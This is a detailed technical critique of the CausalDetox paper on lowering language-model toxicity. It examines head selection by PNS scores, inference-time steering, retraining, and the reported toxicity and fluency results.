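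Setting two heads' outputs to zero can therefore change those outputs by very different amounts. Wang and colleagues don't specify whether they replaced the masked outputs with zeros or averages. If they used zeros, some of the difference between PNS heads and probe-selected heads could reflect how far zero is from each head's usual output. Inserting each head's output from the harmless partner would avoid this problem.

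### From averages to single prompts

Even an accurate average effect doesn't show which toxic outputs the heads caused. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use Pearl's distinction between three types of causal question to explain why. Applied to CausalDetox, the questions are:

- **Association:** do these heads' outputs predict whether a sentence is toxic? The PNS score provides evidence about this.
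- **Intervention:** does masking the heads make the model less toxic on average? The masking test addresses this.
- **Counterfactual:** for a particular prompt that led to toxic text, would the text have been harmless without these heads? PN and PNS are the shares of runs in which the answer to a question of this kind is yes.

Joshi and colleagues argue that evidence about one question can't establish the answer to a later one without further assumptions. In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals, they found that readers could take about half to be stronger than the evidence supported.

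If we treat the average toxicity scores as rates, 25.0% of outputs are toxic normally and 20.9% are toxic with 36 heads masked. With these averages, the heads could be necessary for anywhere from 16.4% to 100% of the toxic outputs. The share is 16.4% if masking never turns a harmless output toxic. It is 100% if masking makes every toxic output harmless but turns 20.9% of all outputs from harmless to toxic.

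The second extreme is unlikely, but a milder version of it is plausible. Some of the 36 heads could suppress toxicity, because the PNS score doesn't measure the direction of a head's effect. Masking all 36 might then prevent toxic text on some prompts and cause it on others. Nam and colleagues also found that a head's role depends on which other heads are active, so a single head might have opposite effects in different contexts.

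According to Joshi and colleagues, answering a counterfactual question requires a causal model that specifies what an intervention leaves unchanged. This is easier with a language model that always picks the most probable token, because researchers can rerun the same prompt and change only the attention heads.

Whether a toxic text would have been harmless without the heads' original outputs still depends on what replaces them. The text might have been harmless with the outputs set to zero, but toxic with the heads' outputs from the harmless partner. Using the partner's outputs fits Wang and Jordan's definition of PNS better, because zero may not be a typical output.

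Wang and colleagues could learn more from the masking test by counting how many prompts switched from toxic to harmless output and how many switched the other way. If they sampled the text randomly, some outputs would switch by chance, and running the unmasked model twice on the same prompts would show how many.

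## Steering and retraining the selected heads

In Wang and colleagues' main tests, steering the heads selected by PNS lowered the toxicity score by 10% to 49%. This always worked better than steering heads chosen with linear probes, though the difference was often smaller than the reported uncertainty. Retraining the selected heads had a smaller effect, and the training objective does not explain why the model became less toxic.

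### How inference-time intervention works

The steering method is inference-time intervention (ITI), which Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, developed to make language models more truthful. They tested LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Linear probes trained on the model's internal activations could often tell a true answer from a false one, and their accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher than that of the model's own answers. ITI is an attempt to make the model use information that its heads already carry. It has five steps:

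1. The software records every head's output at the last token of a question followed by a true or false answer.
2. A linear probe for each head predicts whether the answer is true, and the $K$ heads with the most accurate probes are selected.
3. For each selected head, the average output for false answers is subtracted from the average for true answers. The result is the steering vector $v$.
4. The software measures $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along the direction of $v$.
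5. Each time the model computes the next token, the software adds a multiple of $v$ to the head's output $z$:

$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha\,\sigma\,v$$

The factor $\sigma$ makes the push larger for heads whose output normally varies more. The multiplier $\alpha$ is the same for all heads, and the researcher chooses it by trial and error. Li and colleagues settled on 48 heads and an $\alpha$ of 15. As they increased the strength, a combined score for truthful and informative answers first rose and then fell. A strongly steered model often answers "I have no comment", which is truthful but usually uninformative.

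The effect of steering depends heavily on the direction of the push. Without steering, LLaMA-7B had a combined score of 30.5%. Pushing the selected heads in random directions raised it only to 31.2%, and using the direction that the probe had learned raised it to 34.8%. The difference between the averages worked best, at 42.3%. Li and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ separately for each direction, so the comparison is fair. When they steered every head, the score was only 35.4%.

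Wang and colleagues use the same method with non-toxic and toxic sentences in place of true and false answers. The probe baseline and the PNS method both use the difference between averages as the steering vector, so the comparison is meant to test only the choice of heads.

### Which way the vector points

To lower toxicity by addition, the vector has to point from toxic to non-toxic. Wang and colleagues define it as

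$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(z(x_i^-) - z(x_i^+)\big)$$

The vector $v$ is almost certainly the non-toxic average minus the toxic average, although the text just below this formula mistakenly calls $x^-$ the toxic paraphrase and $x^+$ the non-toxic one. With those labels, $v$ would point towards toxicity and adding it should make the model more toxic, but toxicity fell for all four main models on all three datasets. The appendix also calls $x^+$ the toxic sentence and $x^-$ the harmless one, and the formula for the shuffled control subtracts toxic outputs from non-toxic ones.

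Suppose that a head outputs two numbers instead of 128. Its average output is (0.5, 0.2) on toxic sentences and (0.2, 0.6) on non-toxic ones, so

$$v = (0.2,\,0.6) - (0.5,\,0.2) = (-0.3,\,0.4)$$

If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 5, the software adds $5 \times 0.5 \times (-0.3, 0.4) = (-0.75, 1.0)$. An output of (0.5, 0.2) becomes (−0.25, 1.2). The new output is well past the non-toxic average because the added vector is 2.5 times as long as the gap between the two averages.

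The length of the push also depends on whether the software first rescales $v$ to a length of 1. Li and colleagues describe their method as a shift of $\alpha$ standard deviations, which is only correct if it does. The formula in CausalDetox contains no rescaling, but Wang and colleagues adapted the code by Li and colleagues with only minor changes, so their software may rescale anyway. In the example, this doubles the push:

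| | Formula as printed | Vector rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Vector | (−0.3, 0.4) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Push with $\alpha = 5$ and $\sigma = 0.5$ | (−0.75, 1.0) | (−1.5, 2.0) |
| Toxic average after the push | (−0.25, 1.2) | (−1.0, 2.2) |

The difference is larger for heads with larger outputs. If this head's outputs were all ten times larger, $\sigma$ and the unscaled $v$ would both be ten times larger, so the printed formula would make the push 100 times as long. With rescaling, the push would be only ten times as long, so it would stay the same size relative to the head's normal output.

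The definition of $\sigma$ also varies. In one place it is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along the steering direction, as in the original method, and in another it is the standard deviation of the differences between paired sentences. The two values can differ greatly. For example, if every pair differed by the same amount, the second would be zero and there would be no steering.

Under either definition, the push is the same at every token and for every prompt, harmless or hostile. It comes from sentences given to the model as input, although the aim is to change the model's output.

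### Toxicity scores for four models

Wang and colleagues tested four models on the three datasets. Because they used two-fold cross-validation, swapping the two halves of the data, they never tested a steering vector on the sentences that produced it. The mean toxicity scores, with $\alpha$ set to 5, were:

| Model and dataset | No steering | Probe heads | PNS heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LLaMA-3-8B** | | | |
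| ToxiGen | 0.2499 ± 0.0340 | 0.2081 ± 0.0168 | 0.1829 ± 0.0035 |
| Implicit Hate | 0.2985 ± 0.0190 | 0.2360 ± 0.0165 | 0.2142 ± 0.0181 |
| ParaDetox | 0.4751 ± 0.0416 | 0.3785 ± 0.0529 | 0.3640 ± 0.0301 |
| **Vicuna-7B** | | | |
| ToxiGen | 0.1778 ± 0.0128 | 0.1640 ± 0.0657 | 0.1391 ± 0.0115 |
| Implicit Hate | 0.2278 ± 0.0213 | 0.1950 ± 0.0209 | 0.1547 ± 0.0156 |
| ParaDetox | 0.3865 ± 0.0663 | 0.3580 ± 0.0233 | 0.3475 ± 0.0266 |
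| **Mistral-7B** | | | |
| ToxiGen | 0.1591 ± 0.0140 | 0.1331 ± 0.0047 | 0.1212 ± 0.0019 |
| Implicit Hate | 0.2361 ± 0.0442 | 0.2171 ± 0.0403 | 0.1936 ± 0.0363 |
| ParaDetox | 0.3102 ± 0.0349 | 0.2826 ± 0.0339 | 0.2477 ± 0.0170 |
| **Qwen-7B** | | | |
| ToxiGen | 0.2555 ± 0.0406 | 0.1731 ± 0.0358 | 0.1524 ± 0.0263 |
| Implicit Hate | 0.2833 ± 0.0363 | 0.1671 ± 0.0344 | 0.1446 ± 0.0371 |
| ParaDetox | 0.4559 ± 0.0460 | 0.4345 ± 0.0258 | 0.3811 ± 0.0233 |

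On average, steering the probe heads lowers the score by 0.047 and steering the PNS heads lowers it by 0.073. Choosing heads with probes, the older method, therefore gives about two thirds of the improvement that choosing them with PNS does.

Wang and colleagues report "up to 5.34% greater toxicity reduction" for their method. This figure matches the largest absolute gap in the table, for Qwen-7B on ParaDetox, where the score is 0.4345 with the probe heads and 0.3811 with the PNS heads. The difference is 0.0534 on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes the PNS score 12.3% lower than the probe score. The gap is large partly because steering the probe heads lowered the original score by only 4.7%.

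The evidence that steering reduces toxicity is stronger than the evidence that PNS chooses better heads than the probe does. The error ranges for the unsteered model and the model steered at the PNS heads overlap in only 2 of the 12 comparisons. The ranges for steering the probe heads and steering the PNS heads overlap in 8. Wang and colleagues don't explain whether the ranges are standard deviations, standard errors or another measure. If they come from the two halves of the data, each is calculated from only two numbers, which could explain why they vary so much, from 0.0019 to 0.0663.

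The PNS heads did better in all 12 comparisons, and overlapping ranges don't prove that two methods are equally good. If the methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, the PNS heads would do better in all 12 only once in 4,096 times. But the comparisons share models and sentences, so they are not fully independent.

The choice of $K$ and $\alpha$ may also have favoured PNS. Wang and colleagues report how toxicity changes with these settings for the PNS heads, and describe the chosen values as a good balance between toxicity and text quality. They report no such search for the probe heads, which might do better with other values. A fair test would tune each method separately on data not used for the final comparison.

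Raising $\alpha$ doesn't always help. For LLaMA-3-8B with 36 heads, doubling it from 5 to 10 lowers the score on ParaDetox from 0.3644 to 0.2258 and makes the text much less fluent. For Qwen-7B, the score stays at 0.38 with 36 heads and rises from 0.4113 to 0.4394 with 72 heads.

Two of the researchers also rated outputs from LLaMA-3-8B for 60 prompts, without knowing which method had produced them. They rated 24.0% of the outputs as toxic without steering, 20.3% with the probe heads and 18.4% with the PNS heads. The Detoxify scores give the same order, but the gap between the two steering methods amounts to about one output in 60. With two yes-or-no ratings for each of 60 outputs, every average should be a multiple of 1/120, but none of the three is, so some ratings may be missing.

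In one published example of successful steering, the prompt is an opening about how women should submit to their husbands. The unsteered model generates a justification of the idea, while the steered model generates text that describes it as outdated and recommends mutual respect. In another example, steering turns an insult into a polite complaint about the person's behaviour. Wang and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the method, so they may not be typical.

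### Steering that depends on the prompt

ITI uses one vector per head for all prompts, which Wang and colleagues call global steering. They argue that a single vector may be too coarse, because toxic language takes many forms. The change that makes a racist insinuation harmless may differ from the one that removes a swear word. Their alternative, local steering, builds a new vector for each prompt in three steps.

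First, the software finds the $k$ sentence pairs whose representations in the model are most similar to that of the prompt. It measures the similarity $s_j$ of each pair $j$ by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Next, it averages the differences between the non-toxic and toxic outputs for these pairs, giving more weight to the more similar ones:

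$$v_{\text{local}} = \sum_{j} w_j\,\big(z_j^- - z_j^+\big) \qquad\qquad w_j = \frac{e^{\tau s_j}}{\sum_m e^{\tau s_m}}$$

These are softmax weights, which are positive and sum to one. The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the average favours the closest pairs. For two pairs with similarities of 0.9 and 0.8, setting $\tau$ to 1 gives weights of 0.52 and 0.48, which is almost an ordinary average. Setting $\tau$ to 10 gives 0.73 and 0.27. Wang and colleagues don't report the value they used.

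An average over a few pairs can be unreliable, so the last step mixes the local vector with the global one:

$$v_{\text{mix}} = (1-\lambda)\,v_{\text{local}} + \lambda\,v_{\text{global}}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this is global steering. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the local vector makes up three quarters of the mixture. If the local vector in the earlier example were (−0.7, 0), the mixture would be $0.75 \times (-0.7, 0) + 0.25 \times (-0.3, 0.4) = (-0.6, 0.1)$.

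Wang and colleagues also claim that global steering may miss the moments when toxic concepts are most active and may disturb harmless tokens. Local steering as they define it has the same problem, because it searches for similar pairs only once per prompt and then applies the resulting vector to every token that follows.

On ToxiGen, the best local setting lowered the score for LLaMA-3-8B to 0.1728, compared with 0.1829 for global steering with the same 36 heads and the same $\alpha$. The other local settings were less successful:

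| Pairs used ($k$) | $\lambda$ | 18 heads | 36 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (global steering) | 1 | 0.2381 | 0.1829 |
| 64 | 0.25 | 0.2401 | 0.2359 |
| 128 | 0.25 | 0.2215 | 0.2218 |
| 256 | 0.25 | 0.2191 | 0.1728 |
| 128 | 0.5 | 0.2290 | 0.2127 |
| 256 | 0.5 | 0.2103 | 0.2107 |

Local steering beats global steering in four of the five settings with 18 heads, but in only one of the five with 36 heads. When the settings with an $\alpha$ of 10 are included, local steering does better in 10 of 18 comparisons, just over half.

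The best local result, a score of 0.1728, comes from 256 pairs and 36 heads with $\lambda$ at 0.25. With the same pairs and heads, the score is 0.2107 when $\lambda$ is 0.5 and 0.1829 when it is 1. The vector at 0.5 lies between the other two, so its effect should probably lie between theirs as well, but it is clearly worse than both. Either the effect of steering varies irregularly with $\lambda$, or the noise in the scores is larger than the gap of 0.0101 between the best local result and global steering. Wang and colleagues give no error ranges for local steering, and they tested it on only one model and one dataset. The results therefore don't establish that adapting the vector to the prompt helps.

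### A larger model and other datasets

Wang and colleagues report that CausalDetox also works on Vicuna-13B, which has almost twice as many parameters as Vicuna-7B. The scores offer little support for this:

| Heads steered | $\alpha$ | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0.2127 |
| 18 | 5 | 0.2122 |
| 18 | 10 | 0.2095 |
| 36 | 5 | 0.2038 |
| 36 | 10 | 0.2151 |

The best setting lowers the score by 0.0089, or 4.2%, and the strongest steering raises it slightly. For Vicuna-7B, the smallest reduction on any dataset was 10.1%. The steered results are labeled "ITI (corrected)", but there is no explanation of the correction and no mention of which dataset was used or whether PNS or probes selected the heads. There are also no error ranges, so the 4.2% reduction could easily be noise.

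One possible reason for the weak effect is that 36 heads are a smaller share of a larger model. Another is that the larger model spreads toxicity over more components. Testing more heads on Vicuna-13B would help show whether the set is too small or the method works less well on larger models.

Transfer between datasets gives more encouraging results. Wang and colleagues computed steering vectors from ToxiGen and used them on the other two datasets. They don't specify whether they also kept the heads selected on ToxiGen. The table compares these vectors with vectors from the dataset under test:

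| Model | $K$ and $\alpha$ | Tested on | No steering | Vector from same dataset | Vector from ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 36 and 5 | Implicit Hate | 0.2985 | 0.2142 | 0.2163 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 and 5 | Implicit Hate | 0.2985 | 0.2630 | 0.2758 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 36 and 5 | ParaDetox | 0.4751 | 0.3644 | 0.3634 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 and 10 | ParaDetox | 0.4751 | 0.2975 | 0.2993 |
| Mistral-7B | 18 and 2 | Implicit Hate | 0.2361 | 0.1787 | 0.1825 |
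| Mistral-7B | 10 and 2 | Implicit Hate | 0.2361 | 0.1905 | 0.2005 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 and 5 | ParaDetox | 0.3102 | 0.2477 | 0.2804 |
| Mistral-7B | 10 and 5 | ParaDetox | 0.3102 | 0.3058 | 0.3102 |

For LLaMA-3-8B with 36 heads, the ToxiGen vectors work about as well as the dataset's own. For Mistral-7B on ParaDetox, they achieve half the reduction that ParaDetox's own vectors do with 5 heads. With 10 heads they achieve no reduction, but ParaDetox's own vectors hardly work either.

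The success with LLaMA-3-8B is notable because ToxiGen contains almost no profanity and ParaDetox contains a lot. Wang and colleagues interpret it as a sign that their method finds universal causes of toxicity. But a vector that makes text more polite or formal would also transfer, since the harmless sentences in all three collections are probably more polite than the toxic ones. Li and colleagues also found some transfer for truthfulness, with vectors from TruthfulQA raising LLaMA-7B's accuracy on three other question sets by 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points.

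Good transfer also weakens the case for local steering. If averaging over ToxiGen works as well on swearing as averaging over ParaDetox, then different kinds of toxicity need similar changes, at least in LLaMA-3-8B.

### Why steering doubled the generation time

On an A100 GPU, LLaMA-3-8B took an average of 1.35 seconds per input without steering, 2.72 seconds with global steering and 2.73 seconds with local steering. Wang and colleagues conclude that steering roughly doubles the time, and attribute this to extra computation at each step. But in another table they report an overhead of less than 1% per token for global steering.

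The smaller figure is closer to what the method requires. Steering 36 heads means adding 36 vectors of 128 numbers, or 4,608 additions per token, while a model with eight billion parameters performs billions of operations for the same token. Li and colleagues describe the overhead as close to zero. They also show how to remove it entirely. Global steering adds the same total to the residual stream of a layer at every token:

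$$\text{added vector in layer } \ell = \alpha \sum_{h} W_O^{(\ell,h)} \sigma^{(\ell,h)} v^{(\ell,h)}$$

The sum includes all the selected heads in that layer. A developer can calculate it once and store it in the model as a bias, a constant that the layer adds anyway. Li and colleagues published a version of LLaMA-2-7B edited this way. The doubled time therefore probably comes from the software used in CausalDetox, not from steering itself.

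Both figures could be correct if the steered model wrote about twice as many tokens, because the longer time is per input and the 1% is per token. Wang and colleagues used the same generation settings in each condition but don't report output lengths.

Local steering can't use a permanent bias because its vector changes with the prompt, but it needs only one vector per head for each prompt. Wang and colleagues measured the search for similar pairs at 0.035 milliseconds, which gives little reason to worry about their warning that the search could make local steering too slow for busy applications.

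### Retraining the heads to raise their PNS scores

Retraining would avoid any delay, because the changed model needs no steering. Wang and colleagues adjust the weights $\theta$ of the selected heads to maximise

$$\sum_{\text{selected heads}} \text{PNS score} \;-\; \lambda_{\text{reg}}\, L_{\text{reg}}$$

The first term rewards heads whose outputs have high PNS scores. The second is a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty is meant to preserve fluency, presumably by keeping the model's next-token probabilities close to the original ones. Training on 18 or 36 heads took five passes through the data.

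Wang and colleagues describe the trained parameters as the heads' "projection weights". The PNS score uses a head's output before the matrix $W_O$ acts on it, so training $W_O$ could not change that head's own score. The training must mainly change the matrices that produce that output, such as $W_V$.

A high PNS score means that a head's output predicts well whether a sentence is toxic, so training with this objective makes the selected heads encode toxicity more distinctly. It is not obvious why this should make the model write less toxic text.

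Wang and colleagues argue that training disentangles toxicity from other features. They say that concentrating the responsibility for toxic text in a few heads separates toxic concepts from ordinary language, which makes the model safer and later steering more precise. The claim about steering makes sense, because if a head carries only information about toxicity, pushing its output should disturb little else. The claim about safety does not follow, because a model with a clearer internal signal for toxicity can still use that signal to write toxic text. Wang and colleagues also describe the result in the opposite way, as removing toxicity from the selected heads.

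The objective doesn't distinguish less toxic text from more toxic text, because swapping the toxic and non-toxic labels leaves the PNS score unchanged and the fluency penalty doesn't use the labels. Training the model to unlearn harmless language would therefore maximise the same objective. Any fall in toxicity must be a side effect of making the heads more predictive.

Training may also raise the score more easily by scaling up a head's output. If the regression coefficients stay fixed during training, doubling the variation in a head's output doubles its contributions $a_i$ and quadruples the term $a_i^2$. The head would then influence later layers more strongly without carrying any new information. Refitting the regression after each change shrinks the coefficients and removes this shortcut. Wang and colleagues don't specify whether they kept the coefficients fixed or refitted them.

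### What retraining achieved

Wang and colleagues tested retraining on LLaMA-3-8B with ToxiGen, with and without global steering. The last row of the table is a calculation of what the score would be if the separate reductions simply added up:

| | 18 heads | 36 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.2499 | 0.2499 |
| Steering only | 0.2381 | 0.1829 |
| Retraining only | 0.2200 | 0.2305 |
| Retraining and steering | 0.2011 | 0.1689 |
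| Expected if the effects add up | 0.2082 | 0.1635 |

Retraining 18 heads lowers the score by 12%, and retraining 36 lowers it by 8%. Both reductions are smaller than the uncertainty of ±0.0340 in the original model's score, and the retrained models' scores have no error ranges. It is unclear why retraining twice as many heads lowers the score less. The fluency penalty may have limited the change, or the difference may be noise.

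The lowest score, 0.1689, comes from retraining and steering 36 heads. The effects of retraining and steering roughly add up. With 36 heads, retraining alone accounts for only 24% of the combined reduction, and steering lowers the score by 0.0670 in the original model and by 0.0616 in the retrained one. With 18 heads, retraining accounts for 61% of the reduction, and steering helps slightly more after retraining than before. Wang and colleagues suggest that retraining provides most of the safety gain and makes steering more effective, but only the 18-head results fit this.

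Even if steering had a larger effect after retraining, the result would be hard to interpret. The steering vector is the difference between the head's average toxic and non-toxic outputs, and training lengthens it by moving those outputs further apart. Unless the software rescales the vector, the same $\alpha$ steers the model more strongly.

Wang and colleagues also steered the model retrained on ToxiGen and tested it on the other datasets. On Implicit Hate, with 36 heads, it scored 0.2054, compared with 0.2163 for the original model with ToxiGen vectors. On ParaDetox, retraining lowered the score slightly with 36 heads, from 0.3634 to 0.3591, but raised it with 18 heads and an $\alpha$ of 10, from 0.2993 to 0.3134. All these tests included steering, so they don't show whether the effect of retraining alone carries over to new text.

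### Whether the model has unlearned toxicity

Wang and colleagues describe the retraining as permanently unlearning toxic behaviour. To unlearn something, a model has to lose the ability, not just use it less often. With 18 heads retrained, the model's average toxicity score is still 88% of the original, so the model can still write text that Detoxify scores as toxic.

Wang and colleagues' plots of one head, the sixth in layer 9, also suggest that retraining did not make it unlearn toxicity. They used t-SNE, a technique for displaying high-dimensional data in two dimensions, to plot the head's outputs before and after retraining. The toxic and non-toxic sentences are further apart afterwards, which they consider a sign that training has isolated the toxic concept. Distances between groups in a t-SNE plot are unreliable, but if the plots are accurate, the head represents toxicity more clearly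 than before, which is what the objective trains it to do.

A clearer signal could still lead to safer text if the model has already learned to avoid toxicity. Wang and colleagues generally use instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained to follow requests and usually to decline harmful ones. When the signal is stronger, such a model might object or change the subject. This would fit Chu and colleagues' finding that amplifying heads that detect harmful requests makes chat models refuse more often. If this explanation is right, retraining has made the model better at recognising toxicity, and the same training might not help a model that never learned to avoid it.

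The reduction could also have nothing to do with PNS. Changing the weights of any 18 heads might lower the score a little, and Wang and colleagues didn't retrain random heads or probe-selected heads to check whether the choice of heads mattered. Retraining the same heads with randomly assigned labels would test whether the reduction depends on the information about toxicity.

To test whether the model has unlearned the behaviour, a researcher would have to try to bring it back. They could reverse the steering vectors, use prompts designed to provoke insults, or briefly train both the original and the retrained model on toxic text. If the retrained model became toxic as quickly as the original, the retraining would only have suppressed the behaviour. Wang and colleagues report none of these tests, so their results show at most a small reduction in toxic output on ToxiGen.

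## Whether the text stays fluent and the model stays capable

Steering the PNS heads made the text slightly worse at the settings Wang and colleagues chose, though they claim it lowers toxicity without degrading the text. Perplexity rose in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 6% on average, and the fluency score fell in seven of them. Steering the probe heads degraded the text more. Stronger steering turns the text into gibberish, and the toxicity score then drops partly because gibberish contains few recognisable insults.

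### Perplexity and fluency in the main tests

The table covers the same runs as the toxicity scores in the previous section. Lower perplexity and higher fluency are better.

| Model and dataset | Perplexity: no steering | Perplexity: probe heads | Perplexity: PNS heads | Fluency: no steering | Fluency: probe heads | Fluency: PNS heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ToxiGen** | | | | | | |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 13.01 | 19.42 | 13.02 | 1.50 | 1.49 | 1.74 |
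| Vicuna-7B | 12.15 | 12.31 | 13.08 | 1.59 | 1.28 | 1.37 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.37 | 10.92 | 10.83 | 1.65 | 1.04 | 1.49 |
| Qwen-7B | 9.53 | 9.82 | 10.26 | 1.58 | 1.14 | 1.38 |
| **Implicit Hate** | | | | | | |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 16.38 | 17.45 | 16.98 | 1.40 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Vicuna-7B | 14.88 | 16.89 | 15.15 | 1.55 | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 12.48 | 14.25 | 12.84 | 1.62 | 1.35 | 1.59 |
| Qwen-7B | 16.59 | 18.78 | 17.50 | 1.90 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
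| **ParaDetox** | | | | | | |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 13.00 | 14.95 | 13.44 | 1.47 | 1.25 | 1.37 |
| Vicuna-7B | 12.88 | 14.09 | 13.89 | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.78 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.42 | 10.36 | 10.48 | 1.83 | 1.72 | 1.70 |
| Qwen-7B | 12.19 | 12.87 | 12.93 | 1.97 | 1.95 | 1.97 |

Perplexity is better than with the probe heads in 8 of 12 cases but never better than the unsteered model's, although Wang and colleagues write that it sometimes improves on both.

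On ToxiGen, LLaMA-3-8B's fluency score rises from 1.50 to 1.74, while the other three models' scores fall by between 0.16 and 0.22. The rise could be noise, since the two scores have uncertainties of ±0.36 and ±0.26. Masking six PNS heads in the same model also raises the score, to 1.76, but masking twelve returns it to 1.50. Wang and colleagues also use LLaMA-3-8B on ToxiGen for their masking, local steering and retraining experiments, so those experiments use the model and dataset with the most favourable fluency result.

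Fluency holds up better on ParaDetox, where two models lose about 0.1 and two lose nothing. Weaker detoxification doesn't seem to explain this. Toxicity fell by less on ParaDetox (18% on average) than on ToxiGen (28%), but it fell by 32% on Implicit Hate, where fluency also held up. For Qwen-7B, the fluency scale may be too coarse to show a change, since the model's ParaDetox outputs start at 1.97 out of 2.

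In 8 of the 12 cases, the PNS heads do at least as well as the probe heads on all three measures (toxicity, perplexity and fluency). In the other four, their perplexity is up to 6% higher. Their lower toxicity scores therefore don't come from damaging the text more than the probe heads do, although the probe heads weren't tuned and might do less damage at other settings.

Perplexity and the fluency score sometimes disagree. Masking the top 36 probe heads more than doubled perplexity, yet GPT-4o-mini rated the text's fluency 1.53, slightly above the intact model's 1.50. It is also unclear which model computed the perplexity, because Wang and colleagues name the base model in one place and the model that generated the text in another. If steering stayed on during scoring, a steered model could assign high probability to its own odd text, and perplexity would understate the damage.

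### More heads and stronger steering

Wang and colleagues varied the number of heads $K$ and the strength $\alpha$ on all three datasets. These are the ParaDetox results for the two models that broke down:

| Model | $K$ and $\alpha$ | Fluency | Perplexity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | No steering | 1.47 | 13.00 | 0.4751 |
| | 18 and 5 | 1.28 | 13.25 | 0.3858 |
| | 18 and 10 | 1.24 | 14.53 | 0.2975 |
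| | 36 and 5 | 1.37 | 13.44 | 0.3644 |
| | 36 and 10 | 0.79 | 21.88 | 0.2258 |
| | 72 and 5 | 1.28 | 13.97 | 0.3230 |
| | 72 and 10 | 0.45 | 29.88 | 0.0109 |
| Mistral-7B | No steering | 1.83 | 9.42 | 0.3102 |
| | 5 and 2 | 1.80 | 9.50 | 0.2975 |
| | 5 and 5 | 1.70 | 10.48 | 0.2477 |
| | 10 and 2 | 1.83 | 9.60 | 0.3162 |
| | 10 and 5 | 1.82 | 9.39 | 0.3058 |
| | 18 and 2 | 1.79 | 9.47 | 0.2888 |
| | 18 and 5 | 0.30 | 71.76 | 0.0458 |

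The lowest toxicity scores come with the least fluent text. GPT-4o-mini rates each output 0 (gibberish), 1 or 2, so LLaMA-3-8B's average of 0.45 means that at least 55% of its outputs were rated gibberish. For Mistral-7B with 18 heads and an $\alpha$ of 5, at least 70% were.

For LLaMA-3-8B, increasing the steering strength $\alpha$ harms fluency more than steering more heads. Starting from 36 heads and an $\alpha$ of 5, doubling the number of heads raises perplexity by 4%, while doubling $\alpha$ raises it by 63%. With only 18 heads, doubling $\alpha$ does little harm, and the model's text is less toxic than with 72 heads at an $\alpha$ of 5 and almost as fluent.

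Mistral-7B breaks down abruptly as more heads are steered. With 10 heads at an $\alpha$ of 5, its perplexity is slightly below that of the unsteered model, and with 18 heads it is nearly eight times as high. The breaking point also depends on the dataset. The same 10-head setting scores 1.82 for fluency on ParaDetox, 1.32 on ToxiGen and 0.57 on Implicit Hate. LLaMA-3-8B with 18 heads and an $\alpha$ of 10 scores 1.24 on ParaDetox and 0.77 on Implicit Hate, where its perplexity reaches 36.08. A developer who tuned the steering on one kind of text could therefore make the model lose its fluency on another.

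Steering reduces fluency less in the other two models. On ParaDetox, Vicuna-7B's fluency score never falls below 1.58 and Qwen-7B's never falls below 1.88, though the strongest steering hardly lowers Qwen-7B's toxicity.

Two statements that Wang and colleagues make about the sweep don't match their results. They recommend 18 or 36 heads with an $\alpha$ of 5 for all the models, but Mistral-7B collapses with 18 heads at that strength. In discussing ParaDetox, they also report that going from 18 to 72 heads lowers toxicity in LLaMA-3-8B from 0.2630 to 0.1451 with minimal impact on perplexity. But those toxicity scores are from Implicit Hate, where perplexity rose 29%, from 13.32 to 17.18. On ParaDetox, perplexity rose by only 5%, but toxicity fell much less, from 0.3858 to 0.3230. The 29% rise is also hard to interpret, because the unsteered model's perplexity on Implicit Hate is 16.38, well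 above the 13.32 with 18 heads.

### Why broken text scores as non-toxic

Detoxify learned to recognise toxicity from comments that people wrote, and it gives a string of repeated fragments a low score because the string contains no insults. Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, warn that steering can appear successful just by producing degenerate text. In one example, the steered model continues a threat of violence with disconnected remarks about recruits and a design. Another language model, acting as judge, gave this continuation 0 for toxicity, the best possible score, but only 0.12 out of 2 for fluency.

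A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much breakage could contribute. Suppose that steering did nothing except turn a random share of the outputs into gibberish, with a score of 0 for both toxicity and fluency. Both averages would then shrink by the same proportion. If $T_0$ and $F_0$ are the toxicity and fluency scores without steering, and $F$ is the fluency score with steering, the expected toxicity score is

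$$T_{\text{broken}} = T_0 \cdot \frac{F}{F_0}$$

| Run | Toxicity without steering | Expected from breakage alone | Measured with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, ParaDetox, $K=36$, $\alpha=5$ | 0.4751 | 0.4428 | 0.3644 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, ParaDetox, $K=36$, $\alpha=10$ | 0.4751 | 0.2553 | 0.2258 |
| Mistral-7B, ParaDetox, $K=18$, $\alpha=5$ | 0.3102 | 0.0509 | 0.0458 |
| Vicuna-7B, ToxiGen, main test | 0.1778 | 0.1532 | 0.1391 |
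| Mistral-7B, ToxiGen, main test | 0.1591 | 0.1437 | 0.1212 |
| Qwen-7B, ToxiGen, main test | 0.2555 | 0.2232 | 0.1524 |

Breakage could account for nearly all of the fall in toxicity when Mistral-7B collapses, and for 88% of it when 36 heads in LLaMA-3-8B are steered at $\alpha = 10$. At the recommended setting for LLaMA-3-8B, it could account for 29%. In the main ToxiGen tests, it could account for 64% of the fall for Vicuna-7B, 41% for Mistral-7B and 31% for Qwen-7B.

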